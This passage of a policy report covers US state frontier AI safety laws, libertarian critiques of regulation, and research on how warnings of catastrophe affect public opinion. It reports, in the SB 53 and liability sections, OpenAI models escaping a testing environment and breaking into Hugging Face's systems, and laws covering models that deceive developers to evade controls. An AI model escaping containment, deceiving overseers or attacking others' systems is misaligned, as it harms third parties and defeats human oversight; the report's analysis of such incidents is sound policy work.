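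Opponents had begun campaigning against the bill as soon as it passed. The Chamber of Progress said it would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, though the bill was aimed at companies spending over $100 million on computing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also wanted a veto. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz helps fund, published a letter against the bill and reportedly planned to spend more than $100,000 fighting it and other New York AI bills. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said that Andreessen Horowitz's representatives were calling New York members of Congress to get them to speak out.

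Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had narrower complaints. He thought some definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill was a real risk to smaller companies. The $500 million revenue threshold addresses the second complaint. But these objections date from June, and most were to the whole bill, so they are weak evidence of who proposed each change in December.

Hochul said the law built on California's and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. This aim of consistency explains why she wanted similar definitions and reporting forms, but not the fines, which New York still set higher than California's, or why a shared template ruled out an additional ban.

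### Illinois puts the audits back

By 2026, a sponsor could start from a text that two governors had accepted. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 uses the same core template and adds stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and the yearly independent audit. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

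Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set "a de facto national direction of travel", as Dougherty reported. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. For a company that expects to face state laws anyway, three similar ones are much better than three different ones, and they give Congress a model it can accept.

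TechNet opposed the audits, so a trade association was again less accommodating than the leading developers. Its representative said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is a fair concern about a new profession, and legislators allowed time to address it. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

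The audits are also limited to testing whether a company complied with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said a company could promise to do A, B, C and D, and an auditor could confirm that it did, "and yet it’s still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wanted outside evaluators to judge the risk itself and whether a model was ready for release.

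California took up AI auditing again in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Both appear to regulate auditors more than they require developers to hire them. They may weaken TechNet's objection, since auditors would have official standards to work from. OpenAI endorsed both bills before Newsom signed them, Nair (2026) reported.

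### The first year of compliance

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation under it came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI read the framework differently and said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project replied that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

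The dispute exposes a weakness in any law that enforces a company's own promises, which is that the company knows best what its wording meant. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. But the same accusation would have been a complaint about a voluntary policy before SB 53, whereas the company now has to defend its reading as a matter of law and could be fined up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full law, and much less for OpenAI, so bad publicity and a court's findings are probably bigger deterrents than a single fine.

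A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but an escape does not always involve that kind of deception. A developer could therefore lose control of a model, see it attack another company, and plausibly argue that it need not report the incident to California. The September 2025 amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm, a concession that seemed technical at the time but now looks like one of the most damaging.

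OpenAI asked for a stronger law afterwards. *OpenAI's Push on Regulation* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company suggested amending SB 53 in August 2026. Its proposals included monitoring models during training and evaluation and tightening cybersecurity rules. A year earlier, it had asked to satisfy California's rules through agreements made elsewhere. OpenAI may have changed its position because it was embarrassed by the escape, or because it wanted to shape amendments that looked likely anyway.

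Outsiders have little information about how well the law works. California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027 and will be anonymous. The number of companies the law covers is also unclear. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, made by OpenAI and xAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely disclose their training compute. Anthropic, which made none of the three, described itself as one of the companies the bill would govern.

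### Binding duties or a weak standard

Without the sponsors' compromise, California would probably have had no law at all, because Newsom had already vetoed the stricter bill and Congress had passed nothing. Compared with having no law, SB 53 achieved a good deal. It made it illegal to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, required companies to give the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, and protected safety staff who report dangers.

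The law also did more than copy existing practice, because that practice was uneven. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. SB 53 sets no minimum for such tests, but a company that does none now has to say how it assesses catastrophic risk, and it can be fined for misleading people about that risk.

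The New York bargain is harder to defend on these grounds. Both houses had passed the stronger text, and Hochul could have signed it unchanged. The bill's sponsors may have feared a veto, with good reason after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. But unlike SB 1047, their bill could still have become law when they made the concessions.

Critics of the bargain have the better argument about what these laws require. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" that the participants could agree on. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said in summary that SB 53 requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it. Industry associations fought SB 53 until the end, so the industry as a whole can't be said to have preferred this standard. But the largest developers clearly found SB 53 easier to accept than SB 1047,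 and two of them were backing SB 53's Illinois successor within a year.

The first laws have not stopped later ones from going further. Illinois restored the audits nine months after California dropped them. So far, though, the states have mostly tightened the checks on whether companies keep their promises, while letting the companies decide what to promise. Under California's SB 53, a developer that decides to tolerate a greater risk of catastrophe must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but faces no penalty for the decision itself.

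## The libertarian case against AI safety regulation

Libertarians disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston (2026) disputes warnings of human extinction. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects AI to match people soon at a wide range of mental work, and accepts that a free society may guard against catastrophic misuse. Libertarians on both sides distrust government agencies that would decide in advance which models the public may use. Most of their arguments are stronger against licensing than against the disclosure laws that California and New York passed.

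### What a regulator can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people, so no central authority can collect it. In an essay for the R Street Institute, Metcalf applies this idea to AI, arguing that models serve many purposes that developers and users understand far better than officials do, so a single federal rulebook would fit many of them badly. The forum post *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* summarizes the economist's historical version of the argument, which is that people have a poor record of predicting a technology's effects on society and regulating them.

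Ball's example is compute thresholds, many of which date from a time when a model's abilities came mainly from its first, enormous training run. Developers then learned to train models further after that run, so that they reason through a problem before answering. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes regulating large developers as companies, so that legislators do not have to guess how the next model will work.

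A law based on a wrong guess can also stay in force for a long time. An article in Lawfare argued that state AI laws are not real policy experiments unless legislators state a hypothesis, collect data and set an expiry date.

A government's ignorance about AI is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards, but it is a weak argument against making companies report what they know, since those reports help the government learn. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that governments should avoid overregulating early, and propose that they build the capacity to regulate competently in the meantime. Ball doubts that Congress would pay for this. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. It is short of money and runs on outdated computer systems, even though both parties support its work.

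### Benefits that nobody sees

In a 2023 essay for the R Street Institute, senior fellow Adam Thierer wrote that policymakers must choose between two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, innovators must show that a technology is safe before they use it. Under "permissionless innovation", they may experiment unless the technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws deal with specific abuses. Some legislators favor precaution. A Hawaii bill that Reason criticized would have required the state to act against AI risks even on speculative evidence, and made innovators prove their work does no harm.

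Libertarians object that the victims of precaution are invisible. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the public can learn their names, but if it delays a drug that would have saved as many, nobody can say who would have lived. A cautious official therefore has reason to prefer delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could be even worse than delaying a treatment, because it might slow progress across the whole economy. Thierer's main example, in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, is nuclear power, which he thinks precaution has nearly eliminated.

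In the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who opposes very strong controls on AI, weighed the deaths a pause might cause against the reduction in extinction risk. He noted that about 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI could have saved all of them, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of 0.7% of the people now alive. For them, the pause would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that figure for anyone who mainly cares about people alive today, but he thought a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds by at least ten points.

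Barnett's assumption is very optimistic about AI. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the pause would have to reduce the risk by just 0.07 points. The two men disagree mainly about whether a pause would make anyone safer, which Barnett doubts. The calculation has little bearing on a transparency law, which hardly delays a release.

Permissionless innovation works best when people can survive their mistakes and correct them. Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats covers more now than it did in 2023, because OpenAI's models have escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The law professor Peter Salib is generally skeptical of AI regulation. But in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), he found it puzzling that writers who expect AI disasters and favor targeted rules in principle so often oppose the targeted bills legislators propose.

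Opponents of new rules often say that existing law is enough. According to Just Security, AI companies say this to legislators, then contradict it by arguing in court that the same laws do not apply to AI.

### An agency that everyone would lobby

Ball expects AI developers to be only one of many groups trying to influence an AI regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies could all lose business to AI, and a central agency would give them a single place to lobby for slowing it down. They might ask that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with professional work. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example. Ball thinks these groups have every right to lobby, but that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

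This differs from the more common worry that the leading developers will capture regulation. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes the result as "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". Ball takes capture seriously, but writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. OpenAI's and Google's opposition to SB 1047 fits his view better than it fits the worry about capture.

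Tabarrok warns that safety advocates could get the regulation they want and still regret it, because politicians care most about harm that occurs in their own country and before the next election. Most of the harm from human extinction would occur elsewhere or later. When Sam Altman testified in 2023, Senator Blumenthal quoted his warning about a threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news and the country singer Garth Brooks.

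Tabarrok's historical example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. The act was one of the environmental movement's great successes, but he says it now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels and has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms.

Kokotajlo replied that advocates of regulation already know that governments often fail and that companies capture regulators. He said they want to try anyway because they expect an unregulated race to human-level AI to end worse. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who think everything is doomed should avoid making things worse, in case they are wrong. He feared that strong regulation might lead to totalitarianism, or that governments would be worse than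 companies at keeping AI under human control.

Kokotajlo supported only some kinds of regulation. At minimum, he wanted companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do, what goals and constraints those systems are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe these claims. His most extensive proposal was a single United Nations project in which countries would vote on each major training run. Ball supported something close to the reporting requirement when he and Kokotajlo wrote together for *Time* that year, but few libertarians would tolerate the United Nations project.

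Tabarrok answered that even specific requests can backfire, because environmentalists got the legal powers they asked for and others then used those powers for different purposes. This is a fair warning about permits, but a duty to publish a document gives officials much less power to misuse.

Another commenter pointed out that companies can be as short-sighted as politicians. Tabarrok replied that a company's value today depends on its expected future profits, just as a retiring farmer avoids ruining the soil because that would lower the farm's sale price. But the farmer owns the soil, whereas harm to strangers who have no contract with a developer may not reduce the developer's value unless they can sue or a regulator can fine it.

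### Power for the state and a few companies

Tabarrok also argues that safety rules would leave the most dangerous uses of AI alone, because governments want those uses for themselves. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons, and he expects them to restrict civilian AI while developing AI for military use, surveillance and propaganda. *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank, likewise treats government as a greater threat to liberty than private developers, and proposes that federal agencies use less AI.

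Officials who control releases could also control what models output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after release. Regulators later withheld approval until a model's output conformed to "core socialist values". An American administration with the power to block a company's revenue could demand concessions too.

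Some people outside the movement see a related danger. Encode AI quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that barriers to release would prolong the period when companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts cannot examine.

Kokotajlo thinks some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely, since public reporting would make a secret project impossible. He can be right about reporting and Tabarrok about licensing, because reporting spreads knowledge of powerful AI, while a license gives a few officials authority over it. But reporting rules that exempted military projects would not address Tabarrok's concern.

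### Speech, property and the right to compute

The Cato Institute (2024) presents AI as a tool of expression, which activists can use to translate a message or adapt it for a new audience. If that is right, requiring a license to release a model may be a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which the First Amendment generally forbids. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that unclear powers to punish AI companies put protected expression at risk. This argument is strongest when officials object to a model's opinions and much weaker when they object to its ability to help someone make a nerve agent. No American court has decided how it applies to a license for frontier models, because no such license exists.

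Libertarians have also written their own legislation. In April 2025, Montana became the first jurisdiction to enact a "right to compute", according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right on the state constitution's protections for property and expression. It requires restrictions on the lawful use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law, and reverses the burden of proof in the Hawaii bill.

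The act covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. It binds only state and local government and does not override federal law. Its examples of a compelling interest include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers. The list omits catastrophic risk but is open-ended, and a court would almost certainly accept that preventing mass deaths is compelling. It would be harder to show that a particular rule was narrow enough. The act applies to any "test" or "permit" that restricts the normal use of computing, so a state license for frontier models would be hard to defend. A duty to publish a safety framework might survive, since it does not obviously restrict anyone's use of computing.

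Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under its original title, which refers to "shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Legislators replaced the shutdown duty with a written risk policy that operators don't have to produce until they have deployed the AI system. The act sets no penalty for failing to write one. Legislators also changed the bill in the government's favor by broadening what counts as a compelling interest, which an earlier draft from the Montana Legislature had limited to public health or safety.

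The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, says it made a right to compute one of its "Essential Policy Solutions" for 2026. It backed a New Hampshire bill on this right, HB 1124. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* said the bill would make government focus on "tangible, evidence-based threats". The bill cleared a House committee by 15 votes to 0 and passed the House by voice vote in March 2026. The Senate sent it to interim study in May instead of passing it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

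### Private regulators in exchange for legal protection

Ball doesn't think punishing people who misuse AI is enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, the police would have to pursue every case while the developer had little duty to prevent the frauds. He writes that developers must bear at least some of the cost of the harm their models do to outsiders.

But Ball does not want tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, to be the main way of making AI developers pay. He argues that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first standards, and that plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved, regardless of who was most to blame. Only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners are not liable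 when a caller commits fraud. The comparison is imperfect because developers can train a model to refuse a dangerous request, a point Anthropic made in 2024 about a comparison with laptops.

His alternative would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes safety and security standards. Developers can choose among the regulators or stay out of the system.
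3. The regulator certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them every year.
4. Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort for harm that results from someone else's misuse of its model.
5. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the regulator withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission audits the private regulators and can revoke the license of one that behaves negligently. Every developer that regulator certified then loses its protection.

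The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. Suppose companies A and B both choose that regulator, and B's model causes a disaster. If the commission revokes the regulator's license, A loses its protection from lawsuits too. That risk gives A a reason to choose a stricter regulator. The threat of revocation is less credible if most leading developers use the same regulator, because the commission would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

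Certified developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of a model. Ball gave the example of a model that escapes during internal testing and defrauds people. He wrote this more than a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The plan treats outsiders worse when a model is misused, because the people injured never chose the regulator and could not sue a certified developer that was merely careless. Ball offers two softer versions. In one, the developer's protection from lawsuits would end above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million. In the other, courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

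Neither version helps if the damage exceeds everything the developer owns. Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and give insurers a reason to inspect developers, though insurers limit what they will cover. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment struggling to get insurance at all.

Libertarians disagree about this remedy. Ball acknowledges that some people consider ordinary liability more effective and less intrusive than his plan, which is one reason he made it voluntary. CEI wants more private insurance and warranties, and opposes government promises to cover contractors' losses. A legal duty to buy insurance is less compatible with libertarian principles, but it would still let developers decide whether to release a model.

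Part of Ball's idea has reached Congress. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that drafts of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act included "independent verification organizations", a new kind of private auditor. But the Great American AI Act draft would have required large developers to undergo audits, which Ball would let them refuse.

### Where libertarians and the industry part

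Most of these writers share the industry's wish to override state AI laws. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a proposal he co-wrote in 2024 to preempt state rules on models. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked a House committee for a pause in AI regulation. Londoño (2026) wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute".

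Supporting federal preemption of state AI laws is awkward for libertarians who usually defend state autonomy and who sought a right to compute in Montana. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) answers that states have no authority to impede interstate commerce. It calls preemption "only half the job" and would also bar the federal government from most AI regulation, whereas leading developers generally ask for one national set of rules.

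Libertarians also reject government help that companies might welcome. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* praises the White House's plan but opposes its grants and tax incentives for small businesses that adopt AI. CEI would ban AI subsidies and public-private partnerships, which it associates with cartels. It also notes that many technology executives and trade groups supported President Biden's approach to AI.

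Government vetting of new models produced the sharpest disagreement in 2026. When news outlets reported in May that the White House was considering an approval process, Lyons (2026) predicted in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that the process would add little security and significantly harm competition. Trump withdrew a draft order that month and called it a "blocker", although Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* points out that the order was voluntary.

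His June order invited companies to submit unreleased models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Just Security noted that the order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

Anthropic then expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and judged it worse than an open one. The Food and Drug Administration follows an established process and decides on technical grounds, whereas the White House published no standard for a safe model, relied on verbal evidence and lifted the controls after private talks. The Center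 for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the left.

Companies had more reason to cooperate than a think tank did. Anthropic needed its models back on the market, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. Londoño instead asked Congress for a law that would apply only to significant risks and set clear limits on regulators. The episode weakens the assumption that less legislation means less government power, because the administration acted without a statute written for the purpose.

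In October, Londoño was friendlier to a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the agreement lets the companies define their own oversight. After the November elections, Londoño hoped that the threat of a presidential veto would push the new Congress toward a light-touch law (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

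Technology companies fund some of these think tanks. Google's disclosures have listed Cato, R Street and the Mercatus Center among the organizations that receive its most substantial policy contributions, but do not give the amounts or purposes. Thierer was defending permissionless innovation years before ChatGPT, so donations to R Street are unlikely to have created that view, though they may help it reach more legislators. In his 2025 paper, Ball names his three institutional affiliations, including Mercatus, and thanks people on several sides, among them Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Encode's Nathan Calvin. He also discloses that Clark, who co-wrote the paper that helped inspire the plan, co-founded a company the plan would cover.

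## What warnings of catastrophe do to public opinion and to legislators

Libertarian think tanks write mostly for legislators and their staff, while people who fear a catastrophe from AI have also appealed to the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

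By 2025 the campaigns were blunter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In October the Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

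Some opponents call fears of catastrophe fiction. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* accused California's legislature of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". Others object that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, as a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that editorial. Companies and investors often add that regulation would let China win.

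The argument about China does poorly with voters. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents agreed much less about who should regulate AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

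Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments to test the charge that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

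Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average answers. The p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
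|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
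| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose, though mostly by too little to rule out chance. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The seventh fell in the second experiment, but the drop just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

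Hoes used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result on social media. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but accepts the finding. Someone who uses that phrase is also unlikely to have wanted to vindicate the people who warn of extinction.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses, at least right after they read a few headlines. Critics also worry that the warnings draw the attention of governments and funders away from such problems, which a survey cannot measure. The record on this is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that same week, also covered bias, fraud,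 privacy and lost jobs.

### From worry to support for rules

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 American survey that people who thought AI was dangerous were more likely to want governments to restrict it, both by slowing its development and by banning some systems outright. Support was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. But a survey of this kind cannot show that fear causes the support, because someone who already distrusts large companies may find warnings about their products easier to believe.

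In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news article on AI's risks and others read an article on its benefits. The article on risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits did not lower it. Both articles dealt with jobs, health care, education and public safety, so the experiment does not show what a warning of extinction would do by itself.

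Support for a rule can also rise when nobody's behavior changes. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment that gave some parents information on how unrestricted AI tools might erode children's quantitative skills. These parents changed their minds about the tools' effects and became more willing to support restrictions on everyone, but they wanted the tools just as much as before. This makes sense if a parent fears that a child without the tools will fall behind classmates who have them. The result is also a reason not to treat the popularity of chatbots as evidence that the public doesn't want them regulated.

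In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. The regulations differed in their aim, who would enforce them and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose rules aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than rules aimed at innovation, a gap roughly four times as large as for the other two features. The gap was widest among people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, and it did not vary with left-right ideology.

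The regulations in this experiment concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, so the results are only a rough guide to views on frontier models. Respondents with high incomes, many years of education and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. This may matter for legislatures, because most legislators have more in common with that group than with the average voter.

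### What moves people to act

Telling a pollster that AI needs rules takes less effort than joining a movement to demand them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce such a movement. It gives three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting on suicides linked to chatbots.

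To find out which messages might work better, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last.

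This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. It also doesn't measure what people do afterward. Focus groups raised a doubt about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The middling result for warnings about weapons matters more for legislation than the poor result for warnings about extinction. California's SB 53 covers expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, and a legislator can defend most of the law without mentioning extinction.

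A British trial in 2026 came closer to measuring action. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes how Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On its index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The subject that frightens people most is not necessarily the one that most moves them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Social Change Lab also found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

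The forum post's other evidence is weaker. It compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people to central London in February 2026, with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition is much easier than spending a day at a march. The post also cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but the paper by Trippenbach and Scala, who work at that foundation, puts concern at around 60% and describes it as steady.

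Newcomers may respond better to a long conversation than to a slogan. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

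The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

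These results are poor evidence of how the general public would respond. The attendees had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, the second survey came straight after the talk, and the speaker helped write the paper. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so few were left to persuade. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the chance that attendees felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

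Details about real people also increase concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one risk, such as a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Every story increased concern, but those about a single victim increased it more than those that relied on statistics. Warnings about extinction are therefore at a disadvantage, since there are no past victims to describe.

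### How a question can change a poll

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both had polls showing that Californians agreed with them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, published several polls in which large majorities supported the bill, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision in which opponents clearly outnumbered supporters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording of the Bold Decision poll.

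AIPI then wrote a third version with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. They agreed on every question, as AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* explains.

| Poll | How it described the bill | Arguments included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests; liability for catastrophes if developers had not taken precautions | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
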